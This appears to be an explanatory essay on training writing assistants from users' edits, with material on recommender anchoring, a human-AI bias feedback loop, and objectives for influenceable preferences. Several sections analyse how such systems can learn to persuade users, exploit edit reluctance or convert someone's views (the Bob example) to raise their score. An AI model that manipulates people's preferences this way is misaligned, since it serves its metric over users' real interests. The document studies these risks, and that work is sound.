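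The cost method can also give the right answer, 80 percent. If replacing an email costs 1 and keeping it costs 0, the average cost is 0.3 for a formal draft and 0.075 for an informal one. The method then gives 80 percent when β is about 0.063.

Users' behavior could now change in one of two ways. In the first, some people who had wanted an informal email come to prefer a formal one after seeing a formal draft, so users change formal drafts with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. They treat informal drafts as before. In the second, nobody's preference changes, but users are busier and fix only one in eight wrong drafts of either kind. Both probabilities then fall by a factor of three, to 0.1 for formal drafts and 0.025 for informal ones.

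| Share of informal emails each method learns (users want 80%) | Imitation | DPO (β = 1) | Cost method (β = 0.063) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original users | 36% | 80% | 80% |
| Formal drafts persuade some users | 18% | 57% | 14% |
| Users are busier | 19% | 80% | 27% |

DPO still learns 80 percent from the busier users because their reluctance to edit cancels out of the ratio. When users are persuaded by formal drafts, that effect stays in the ratio. The edited pairs are then 12 to 1, which the correction brings to 4 to 3, so DPO learns 57 percent. Imitation gives nearly the same answer in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from its result whether users were busier or had been persuaded.

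Laziness, like anchoring, can bias the fine-tuned model if it prevents more edits in one direction than in the other. If clinicians find it easier to delete an unnecessary follow-up question than to notice that one is missing, DPO will train the model to ask fewer questions than they want, even if no draft has changed what they want.

The edits from persuaded users also look normal. With only two texts, any pair of editing probabilities above zero satisfies the balance equation for some ideal policy, and here they exactly fit an ideal of 57 percent. With three texts, A, B and C, a developer could test the equation by multiplying the probabilities of changing A to B, B to C and C to A. The result should equal the product for the same loop in reverse. But this test misses a reluctance to give up A that is equally strong whatever the alternative. Each product includes one edit that starts from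 A, so the reluctance lowers both by the same factor and they stay equal.

### How much more data helps

Misra and colleagues prove limits on how badly each method can do. For imitation, the limit includes an error that remains however many edits the developer collects. If *D* is the distance between the reference policy and the ideal one, and γ is the lowest probability that a user turns a draft into the single best text, the learned policy may still be as far from the ideal as

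(1 − γ) × *D*.

This is because a round of editing is only guaranteed to remove a fraction γ of the distance, and imitation reproduces the edited texts. In the email example, *D* is the difference between 10 and 80 percent, or 0.7, and γ is 0.3. The formula's upper limit on the gap is therefore 0.49, and the actual gap is 0.44. For the busier users, γ is 0.1, so the limit is 0.63, and the actual gap is 0.61. A million more emails would only make the estimates of 36 and 19 percent more precise.

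Repeating the process does help. The paper analyses a version that trains on the edits, writes new drafts with the trained model, and trains again on the edits to those drafts. With the original users, the share of informal drafts would rise from 10 percent to 36, 53, 63 and then 69 percent over four rounds, and would approach 80 percent with more rounds. If formal drafts persuade people, the share would approach 57 percent instead, the same wrong share that DPO reaches in one round.

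The limit for DPO has no such term, so DPO's error should shrink towards zero with enough data. How much data is enough depends on *coverage*, which roughly means whether the edited pairs include the kinds of text that the trained model might write.

One step in the proof treats the data as if users had replaced every draft with a fresh text from the ideal policy, which the balance equation does not guarantee. In the email example, users would have to fix every wrong draft, but they fix only three in eight. The argument should still work if the developer measures coverage on the pairs that users actually produce, but coverage then gets worse as people edit less. Among the busier users, only 25 of 10,000 drafts change from informal to formal, and an estimate based on 25 edits is unreliable. Partial editing therefore hurts DPO too, but more data can fix the problem.

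The cost method has a different weakness. It needs the old drafts to include enough texts like the ideal ones, and it works best when a simple function can predict the cost.

### Training on thorough and partial edits

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues reused the summary and email tasks from CIPHER. A fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. A larger one, Qwen3 32B, simulated the user, editing them to fit hidden written preferences. The researchers collected edits for each task twice, once from a "strong user" who edited for every preference and once from a "weak user" who edited for a random selection of them.

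Each trained model then wrote 200 new drafts, all for the strong user. The score is the number of word edits divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. A score above 1 means there were more edits than words in the draft. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
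|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Imitation | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

The results for imitation largely matched the theory. Training the model to imitate thorough edits reduced the editing of summaries by over 40 percent, while training it on partial edits reduced it by almost nothing. Partial edits also gave worse results on emails, although the difference was small.

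The results for DPO fit the theory less well. With emails, DPO did equally well on both kinds of edit and beat imitation on each, as one would hope. With summaries, it beat imitation on partial edits, but only by 0.10, while imitation's results varied by about 0.19 between runs. When a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time, the gap shrank to 0.01, with imitation at 0.770 and DPO at 0.780. Training with DPO on thorough edits of summaries gave worse results than no training, which the theory doesn't predict. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The researchers trimmed long repetitions from every method's output before scoring it, but repetition may still have contributed to the poor result.

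The two combined methods were more reliable. One adds the imitation and DPO formulas, with a weight on imitation, and did far better on summaries than either alone. Berger and colleagues also got their best translations from imitation followed by preference training. The other method keeps all three trained models and chooses one before each draft. It mostly picks the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, but favours models it has rarely tried because their early scores may have been bad luck. Misra and colleagues report that this second method had the smallest worst-case gap from the best result, but its 0.159 is effectively tied with the first method's 0.161.

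The edits in these experiments came from simulated users, not people. The weak user resembles the busier users in the email example, who know what they want but correct only part of the draft. Its preferences were fixed, as in the tests of CIPHER, so the experiments could not test whether AI drafts persuade users. The researchers list a study with people as future work.

Real users' reactions are probably harder to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on feedback from ordinary chatbot conversations, such as requests for clarification. Using the content of that feedback helped on a test of short, human-designed questions, but not on longer, more complex ones. Chat replies aren't edits, but they share the problem that the user is trying to get something done, not teach the model.

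### Why persuasion lowers the edit cost

The theory defines the best draft as the one that users edit least. If *c*(*x*, *y*) is the average edit cost of draft *y* in context *x*, the ideal policy is

π⋆(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(−*c*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the "ideal" in the balance equation is built from the reference policy and from how people edit drafts. In the original email example, it happens to match what users wanted before they saw a draft. Nothing in the definition requires this.

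The formality scale shows the consequence. The user with a prior preference at 2 and *k*(1 − *s*) = 1/3 edits a draft at 8 by 2 points. A developer who wants to halve that has several options:

- Write the draft at 5, which is closer to what she wants.
- Leave the draft at 8 and make it more persuasive, so that *s* rises from 2/3 to 5/6 (with *k* = 1).
- Leave the draft at 8 and make it more tedious to fix, so that *k* falls from 1/3 to 1/6 (with *s* = 0).

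All of these lead to an edit of 1 point, so the edit cost is the same for each. If the assistant should serve her prior preference, only the first helps her.

In the email example, the cost method is the most vulnerable of the three. When formal drafts persuade some users, a model trained with this method writes informal emails only 14 percent of the time, although users would have wanted them 80 percent of the time. If persuasion left users with only a 0.05 chance of changing a formal draft, the edit cost would be 0.05 for formal drafts and 0.075 for informal ones. A developer who cared only about edit cost would then have the model write every email formally.

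This can happen even if nobody wants a persuasive model. If certain phrasings happen to discourage editing, a system that favours whatever users edit least will use them more. The method that chooses among trained models does this by sending more and more requests to the model whose drafts users edit least. It would also favour a model whose mistakes are hard to spot.

How far this would go in practice is unknown. A model trained once on a fixed set of edits, whether by imitation or DPO, can learn only the influence that the old drafts already had. A system that keeps trying new drafts and measuring the edits could discover more. Theorists have proposed formal definitions of influence on preferences, which an objective could use to penalize such influence, but this objective includes no such penalty.

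### Correcting for the draft's influence

One option is to judge drafts by something other than how much users edit them. *Actionable Feedback* shows why this can be necessary even when the drafts haven't persuaded anyone of anything. It trained three small models to summarise hospital stays by imitating edited summaries. Real edits of this kind aren't public, so another model simulated them using summaries written by clinicians.

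Imitating the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' in content but less accurate. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, overlap with the clinicians' medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while an accuracy rating on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 3.39 to 1.94. A developer who measured only similarity to the final text would have seen only the improvement. The edits had added facts that weren't in the patient's notes, and the model learned to add unsupported facts too.

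When the researchers filtered the edits before training by undoing additions that the notes didn't support, the models kept much of the gain in content with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the notes than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. In nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's. The test was small, but its results agree with the automatic scores.

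This works for facts because they can be checked against the notes, but no such record exists for how formal an email should be. Having users choose between finished versions would correct for the effort of editing, but not for the draft's influence on what they prefer.

Random drafts help less here than they do on the formality scale, where the pull is constant. If the assistant wrote half its drafts informally, users in the original example would change 375 out of 10,000 from informal to formal instead of 75, and DPO would have a much better estimate of the probability of that change. But if formal drafts are persuasive, users would still change them to informal with probability 0.1, and DPO would still learn 57 percent. Users would also get more drafts that the system predicts they will dislike.

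A developer can measure the draft's influence directly by having users write without one. If 100 users each wrote one of these emails unaided, about 80 of the emails would be informal, give or take 8, which is enough to rule out the 57 percent estimated from the edits. The result would also show that the odds estimated from the edits are too low by a factor of about three, and the developer could apply that correction to thousands of other edits.

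Real emails differ in many ways besides formality, and correcting for one feature doesn't correct for the others. The developer would need enough unaided texts to compare length, hedging, structure and any other features the model might influence. The problem of missing information also remains with unaided writing. *Actionable Feedback* also tried imitating summaries that clinicians had written themselves, and found a similar trade-off, because the clinicians had included facts that weren't in the notes given to the model. For hospital summaries, a developer would therefore need to remove unsupported facts even from text written without a draft.

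## Measured feedback loops in recommender ratings and judgements of faces

If drafts influence users, a model retrained on their edits learns from that influence, and its new drafts may influence users further. None of the experiments so far followed real people and a retrained system through this loop. Research comes closer with two simpler tasks, in which people rate films, television shows and jokes or judge whether faces look sad or happy.

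| Part of the loop | Ratings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| A system learns from people's judgements | Real data | Real data |
| Its output changes people's judgements | Experiments | Experiments |
| The system learns from the changed judgements | Simulation only | No test |

### Ratings that move towards a prediction

A *recommender system* predicts how much someone will like a film or product, usually from her past ratings and those of people with similar tastes. Many systems show the prediction as a star rating. The user later gives her own rating, which becomes training data for future predictions.

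Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, worried that ratings influenced by predictions would be less useful for making new predictions. They asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When people saw a prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

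Those people may have forgotten how much they liked the film, so Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, had people rate things they had just seen. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. All but 29 saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, supposedly from a recommender system.

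People who saw the high prediction before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and people who saw the low one gave it 2.78. Those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. Ratings were similar when the prediction appeared after the episode (3.43 and 2.88), so the prediction probably affected how people chose a rating more than how they experienced the show.

Some participants read that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. The gap between their high and low groups was only 0.25 stars, which was not significant, compared with 0.70 for the confident version. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond to how reliable the source seems as well as to the number. With about 30 people in each group, though, the difference between 0.70 and 0.25 could be due to chance.

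The second experiment used a working recommender, which picked a show for each of 197 people. Each person saw the system's real prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Measured against the real prediction, ratings were 0.52 stars higher in the raised group than in the lowered group, about half a standard deviation. Showing the real prediction made no difference compared with showing nothing.

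In the third study, 61 people each rated 40 jokes while seeing predicted ratings, most of which had been altered by up to 1.5 stars. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for each star of alteration, and the relationship was roughly linear. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the journal article on this research, also describes the effect as continuous and linear.

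Giving 2 stars takes no more effort than giving 4, so *k* in the earlier arithmetic is plausibly 1. The 0.35 is then an estimate of *s*, the strength of the pull. The same calculation for the television experiments gives about 0.23 and 0.17.

Nothing depended on these ratings, so people may have given them carelessly. But in later experiments, participants named the price they would pay for a song, and an extra star in the displayed prediction raised that price by almost 20 percent. This happened even when they had to listen to a sample first. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review this work and note that little research has tested how long the effect lasts. The effect could therefore be anchoring or a lasting preference shift.

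Either way, it makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have given a show 3 stars, but sees a prediction of 4 and gives it 3.35. The prediction was wrong by 1 star, but the developer measures an error of only 0.65. CIPHER's false confirmations are a more extreme case, in which the measured error can fall to zero.

### Correcting ratings or changing the display

If everyone's rating moved by 35 percent of the distance to the prediction, a developer could undo the effect after collecting the ratings. For a displayed 4 and a rating of 3.35, the original opinion would be

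(3.35 − 0.35 × 4) / (1 − 0.35) = 3.

As with edits, though, a single correction for everyone fails if people differ in how far they move, and people in the joke experiment did seem to differ. The correlation between the alteration and the shift in a person's ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Some of that spread is noise, since each person rated only 40 jokes with predictions.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tested a correction algorithm of this general kind and found it "very problematic", most likely because the effect varies so much between users and items. The 2022 review is more positive, citing a 2017 method that assumes people conform to earlier ratings when these are close to a product's real quality and react against them when they are far from it. The method improved predictions of later ratings, but people presumably saw the earlier ratings before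 giving their own, so the improvement does not show that the method can recover what people would have thought on their own.

Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance*, found that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough to correct the bias well. They propose two methods that use additional information a platform could collect.

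Changing how predictions are displayed has worked better. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) compared seven ways of showing a prediction. Graphical displays influenced ratings less than numbers did, but none of the seven removed the effect. The influence was stronger when the prediction and the user's rating used the same format, such as a number of stars.

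Recommending a show without displaying a predicted rating may avoid the problem. In further experiments described in the 2022 review, lists of top recommendations had no detectable effect on ratings unless they also showed predicted ratings. The researchers could not compare randomly raised and lowered predictions, as they had in earlier experiments, so they used a less sensitive test, comparing lists labelled as top recommendations with lists without that label. The result held for both personal recommendations and lists based on average ratings.

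A recommender can hide its prediction and still recommend the show, but a writing assistant can't use the same fix because users need to see a draft to edit it.

#### A simulated recommender that learns from influenced ratings

Zhou and colleagues also simulated what happens when a recommender keeps retraining on ratings that its own predictions have influenced. This influence made the predictions less accurate and left the simulated users with less relevant and less varied items. Large influences did disproportionate damage, and the effects were worst for items that were unpopular or hard to tell apart. In a 2022 version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues report that deliberately altering a few predictions for a short time had lasting effects on what users consumed.

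This is the only part of the ratings research in which the system learns from people it has influenced, and those people are simulated, responding to predictions as the researchers specify. Real users might come to distrust a recommender whose suggestions kept getting worse, and the experiment with the tentative prediction suggests that distrust could weaken the recommender's influence.

### A small bias in judging faces

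Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained an algorithm on people's judgements and then showed its answers to other people. First, 50 participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1 percent of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points.

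The researchers used these 5,000 answers to train a type of neural network common in image recognition. It classified about 65 percent of new arrays as more sad, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, its bias was only 1 point.

The exaggeration seems to come from noise in people's answers, which were right only 63 percent of the time. In the extreme case, the answers are random except that 53 percent are "sad". The faces then don't help predict the answers, so the most accurate strategy is to say "sad" every time, which matches 53 percent of the answers. Saying "sad" for a random 53 percent of arrays would match only about half. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on random answers with a 3-point bias, and it called every array sad. When they added the same bias to otherwise correct answers, the network's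 bias stayed at 3 points.

Another 50 people then worked alongside the biased network. They first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9 percent of them more sad, so on average they started with no bias. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They changed it in 32.7 percent of the cases where the network disagreed and in 0.3 percent of the cases where it agreed.

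More important for a feedback loop, participants' first answers also changed, and they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that array. They called 50.7 percent of the arrays "more sad" in the first block of 50 and 61.4 percent in the last, with an average of 56.3 percent over all six blocks. Since they could not have been copying the network's answers, they had apparently learned its bias and started applying it themselves.

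These answers are a little like the emails a user writes without a draft after working with an assistant. But participants gave them in the same session, while new answers from the network arrived every few seconds. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown whether the bias would last.

#### Working with people instead

To see whether people would amplify the bias in the same way, the researchers replaced the network with another 50 participants. These people saw 100 answers from the original group and then judged new arrays. They classified 54.8 percent of the arrays as "more sad", which was not significantly different from the original group's 53.1 percent. Another group then worked with them in the same way the earlier group had worked with the network.

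Two more groups received false information about their partner. One saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Own first answers "more sad", first block | Own first answers "more sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
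| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change (51.5% on average) | |

The label had a large effect on whether people changed their answer, much larger than the source's. Both the label and the source affected how people's own judgements drifted. This supports the television experiment's conclusion that people's trust in a source matters, and the evidence here is stronger.

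Average judgements did not go past the partner's own bias in any of the four groups. People who thought they were working with an AI but saw human answers drifted to 54.6 percent, almost exactly their partners' 54.8 percent. People who worked with the real AI reached 61.4 percent, below its 65 percent. They became more biased than the people whose answers had trained the AI only because the AI had already amplified the bias in those answers.

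#### Moving dots and pictures of managers

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always correct, and another was about 25 points too high. Working with the biased one raised people's average error towards the right from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while working with the accurate one reduced their typical error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. The researchers had written these algorithms by hand, so the experiment tests only how an algorithm's output changes people's judgements.

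They also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. After brief exposure to the generated images, they picked the white man 38.2 percent of the time, up from 32.4 percent. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. The influence ran in the same direction as with the faces, but nobody retrained the image generator on these choices.

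### Three rounds with simple numbers

The face experiment stopped after one round, but simple arithmetic can show what would have to be true for the bias to keep growing. Suppose that a system trained on people's answers multiplies their bias by *a*. A new group of people, who start with no bias, then moves a share *r* of the way towards the system. The new group's bias is

new bias = *r* × *a* × old bias.

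The table uses invented numbers. People start with a bias of 2 percentage points, and the system triples whatever bias it learns. In one case, people move halfway towards the system, and in the other, a fifth of the way.

| | Growth (*a* = 3, *r* = 0.5) | Decay (*a* = 3, *r* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 2 | 2 |
| System, round 1 | 6 | 6 |
| People, round 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| System, round 2 | 9 | 3.6 |
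| People, round 2 | 4.5 | 0.72 |
| System, round 3 | 13.5 | 2.16 |
| People, round 3 | 6.75 | 0.43 |

The bias grows if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. As long as people don't overshoot the system, *r* is at most 1, so the bias can grow only if the system exaggerates it. People must also move far enough toward the system, because those who mostly ignore it pass on little of its bias. If the system triples a bias, for example, they must move more than a third of the way for the bias to grow.

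In the face experiment, the network multiplied the bias by about 5, and people then moved about 42 percent of the way towards the network's judgements on average. The product is about 2.1, well above 1, which suggests that the bias would grow. With human partners, the last group's judgements rose by only 0.9 points over their baseline, less than the 3-point bias at the start of the chain, which looks more like decay.

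Projecting the 2.1 forward for many rounds would be a mistake, because the bias can't exceed 50 points and *a* isn't a fixed property of the network. It was about 1 for accurate answers and about 17 for random ones. People who all follow the same AI may also give more consistent answers than the original group did, which could reduce the exaggeration next time.

The calculation also assumes new people in every round, while a writing assistant mostly has returning users. If the shift lasts, they start each round where they ended the previous one. With the numbers from the decay column, the system's bias of 6 would move people from 2 to 2.8, a fifth of the distance. The next two rounds would move them to 3.9 and then 5.5. The same system with the same degree of influence can therefore produce decay if the effect wears off between rounds and growth if it doesn't, which is a practical reason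 to find out whether drafts cause anchoring or a lasting preference shift.

With ratings, a recommender that learned the average rating exactly would have an *a* of 1. If people moved 35 percent of the way to its predictions, an initial error of 1 star would shrink to 0.35, then 0.12, then 0.04. Anchoring would slow the correction without amplifying the error. Such a delay may explain part of the loss of accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' simulation. But recommenders also use ratings of one item to predict ratings of others, so an error could spread before it faded.

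### What changes when people edit drafts

Ratings and judgements of faces are single values that people can change with a click, so they have little reason to accept an answer they disagree with. This makes both tasks good for measuring influence. Editing a draft takes work, so users may leave in text they disagree with, which can keep a feedback loop going even if the draft hasn't influenced their judgement.

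Suppose the 2 points in the growth column measure how much more formal users' emails are than what they would have written alone. The system triples this excess to 6 in its drafts. Users want none of it, but they stop editing halfway and send emails with an excess of 3. A system trained on those emails writes drafts with an excess of 9, and the numbers continue as in the table. The drafts keep getting more formal although nobody's preferences have changed. In the face experiment, by contrast, people's judgements had to shift before the bias could reach the next round.

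Whether a language model would exaggerate in this way depends partly on its training. The network in the face experiment had to choose between two answers, so a slight majority in the training data could become a large one in its output. Training a model to imitate should keep *a* closer to 1, while preference training can produce more exaggeration, as DPO did in the earlier email example with β at 0.5.

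Each feature of an email could also have its own values of *a* and *r*. If users always fix the greeting but rarely reorganise the paragraphs, an overly formal greeting would disappear after a few rounds while an odd structure became more pronounced. The total amount of editing could fall throughout, because users seldom edit the feature that is getting worse.

Such a change would also be harder to notice than the bias in the face experiment. Glickman and Sharot knew that exactly half of the arrays were more sad than happy, so they could measure the bias at every stage. An email has no correct answer to measure against, so a developer would need emails written without AI help for comparison in every round.

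## Reward functions that the system can influence

A developer who collects unaided emails in every round might find that a user who once wrote chatty emails now writes formal ones. The developer would still have to choose which preference the next draft should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this choice for AI systems in general, comparing eight possible answers and finding problems with all of them.

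### A preference inside the state

Researchers often model a system that acts repeatedly as a *Markov decision process*. The model has a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a *policy*, a way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

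Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* lets it change. They write θ for the person's current frame of mind, and each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*),

the probability that action *a*, in situation *s* and with the person at θ, leads to situation *s*′ and leaves the person at θ′. For a writing assistant, *s* is the email to be written, *a* is the draft and θ is the formality the user prefers. The draft's pull on her target in the earlier arithmetic is one simple version of this rule.

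θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including beliefs and moods, so anchoring counts as a change in θ for as long as it lasts, while partial editing leaves θ alone.

The same draft now has a different score under each θ. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Making θ part of the state helps the system predict how she will change, but the designer must still decide which θ to use when scoring each draft.

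In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a system can turn him into a believer by showing him some. The reward for showing them is −100 under his original preferences and 100 once he believes. If the reward at each step depends on Bob's preferences at that time, the later rewards outweigh the initial loss over more than two steps, so the best policy is to convert him. In another example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired and wants them once she is energised. The rewards are the same as in Bob's example, so a designer can't distinguish the two cases from the formal model alone, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob.

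### One writer under eight objectives

Consider a writer with a prior preference of 2 on the formality scale. She reads a draft at 8 and now wants a 5, so the draft has moved her halfway. Suppose that this shift lasts and that later drafts also move her halfway. To give the assistant a reason to prefer some users' tastes to others, suppose too that it writes best at 8 and gets clumsier with each point below that. The cost of a draft at *a* to someone who prefers θ is

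|*a* − θ| + 0.6 × |8 − *a*|,

and the reward is minus the cost. Writing with no draft costs her 2 points of effort, plus any gap between her text and the θ that scores it. These numbers are invented.

The table shows which next draft each objective favours. This can depend on whether the designer counts from before the first draft, when the user preferred 2, or from today, when she prefers 5.

| Objective | Preference that scores the draft | Counting from before the first draft | Counting from today |
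|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preference | The one she had at the start | 2 | 5 |
| Current preference, one email at a time | The one she has when the draft arrives | 5 | 5 |
| Current preference, over several emails | The same, added up over all the emails | 8 | 8 |
| Final preference | The one she ends up with | 8 | 8 |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the assistant | 2 | 5 |
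| Current preference, no influence allowed | The current one, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the assistant | Already violated | 5 |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every one she could come to have | Already violated | About 5 |
| Privileged preference | One that the designer chooses | The designer's choice | The designer's choice |

Judged by her initial preference, the best draft is a 2, although she now wants a 5. Reading that draft pulls her back to 3.5, and more drafts like it would bring her close to 2. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment *reward lock-in*. Optimising for an initial preference can also lead someone to abandon it. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the assistant encourages a man to become a poet because that is his greatest ambition, and he then hates being one.

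Judged by her current preference, the best draft for a single email is a 5, with a penalty of 1.8. Over several emails, the best first draft is an 8. Its penalty is 3, which is 1.2 higher, but it leaves her at 6.5, where each later draft has a penalty of 0.9 instead of 1.8. Two more emails are enough to make up for the extra 1.2. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible preferences, where the change can't be undone. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than any available without it, influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

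Planning only one step ahead can also cause problems. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later, and a system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

The final preference favours an 8 even for a single email. A draft at 8 moves her preference to 6.5 and gives a loss of 1.5 by that new standard, while a draft at 5 gives a loss of 1.8. Carroll and colleagues think that common methods of training language models on human ratings resemble this objective, because people rate a response after they have read it. Training on edits looks similar, since a user edits with whatever preference she has after reading the draft.

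The remaining objectives mostly try to limit influence. The natural shifts objective would favour a 3 if a new job would have made her a little more formal anyway, but it gives no credit for improvements that only the assistant could bring about. The "unambiguous improvement" objective (ParetoUD in the paper) accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as having no assistant under every preference she could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it looks for one that no other policy can improve on under some of those preferences without doing worse under others. At the first email, this objective and the one that forbids influence would both have favoured no draft, because a draft at 2 would have left her preference unchanged but carried a penalty of 3.6, compared with 2 for writing by herself.

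Both objectives share this caution. For Bob and for Diana, ParetoUD accepts only the policy of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow influence people may not want or are impractically cautious. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. They assume that the designer knows how the person's preferences change, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

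The last column of the table suggests another danger. A developer who re-estimates users' preferences every month in effect measures change from today's preferences. The 5 that the first draft produced becomes the new starting point, and following the cautious objectives then preserves it.

If the 5 was only anchoring and she is back at 2 by the next email, every objective except perhaps a privileged preference favours no draft, because writing alone gives her a loss of 2 and even the best draft gives her a larger one. The choice of objective matters much more if the shift lasts.

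### Which preference should count

The argument for using the user's prior preference as the standard is that the assistant did not help form it. With any later standard, the system can improve its score by changing the person who does the scoring. If Bob ends up grateful for his conspiracy theories, the policy produced his gratitude, so it is poor evidence that the policy was good for him.

But suppose the writer learned something from the draft. It put the request in the first line, and she realised that her colleagues had been missing the requests at the end of her chatty emails. Holding her to a 2 would discard a lesson she is glad to have learned. Defenders of the prior preference could reply that she had always wanted her colleagues to answer and the draft only taught her how to get answers, so the standard should be her earlier aims rather than her earlier style. This reply fits her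 case, but it is harder to apply to someone who simply comes to enjoy formal prose.

Users may also have no definite prior preference. In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on this research, including evidence that expressed preferences depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or price them. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that an arbitrary number could influence what people said they would pay for a product, though their prices for different products still made sense relative to one another.

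This is a serious problem for anyone trying to recover a formality preference of 2. If the writer has never had to turn down a job offer, she may not already want a particular level of formality for that email, and asking her to write one unaided would partly create the preference it was supposed to measure. Consistency afterwards would be only weak evidence that she had the preference all along. She might reliably write to her boss more formally than to her friends, but all of her emails might still be three points more formal than they would have been if her first draft had been chatty.

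It doesn't follow that all preferences are equally unsettled or that a system may create any preference. Someone who has sent a colleague a thousand emails probably has a fairly definite style for writing to that person. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Even if people had no settled style beforehand, randomly assigning them formal or chatty drafts and comparing their later emails would still measure the drafts' influence.

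A third view is that the preferences that matter are those the writer would endorse on reflection. This can distinguish learning from being worn down. The writer whose colleagues now answer her emails would presumably keep the change after thinking about it. If she had merely got used to "regret to inform", she might go back to "sorry, can't make it". *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also distinguishes legitimate changes in moral judgements over time, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Later judgements may deserve more weight if they come from deliberation, but a developer has to know why a judgement changed before applying this rule.

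It is hard to find out what someone would endorse. Philosophers have described ideal observers who are fully informed, impartial and calm, but as Carroll and colleagues point out, nobody can put a real user in that condition. Kanwal and Tran propose the more practical standard of how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back at the end on the whole course of events. This standard again relies on her final preference, so a thoroughly persuaded writer would not be dissatisfied.

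For this reason, they combine reflection with other limits, including one on how far a system may move someone's preferences. This limit caps the distance at each step between the preference expected with the system and the preference expected under some baseline. It also caps the sum of those distances over time. Suppose the baseline is that the writer stays at 2 and the cap at each step is 1 point. Her first draft could be no higher than 4, which would move her to 3. If she stayed there, a total allowance of 10 would be used up after ten emails, because the sum counts the gap again each time. Anchoring that wore off between emails would use up much less.

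Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for education could be a human tutor instead of the absence of AI. By analogy, if a good human editor would have moved the writer to 4, the assistant could move her to 4 without using any of its allowance. Another of their limits forbids making factual errors worse, so an assistant could not make her more formal by leaving her with the false belief that her colleagues find chatty emails rude.

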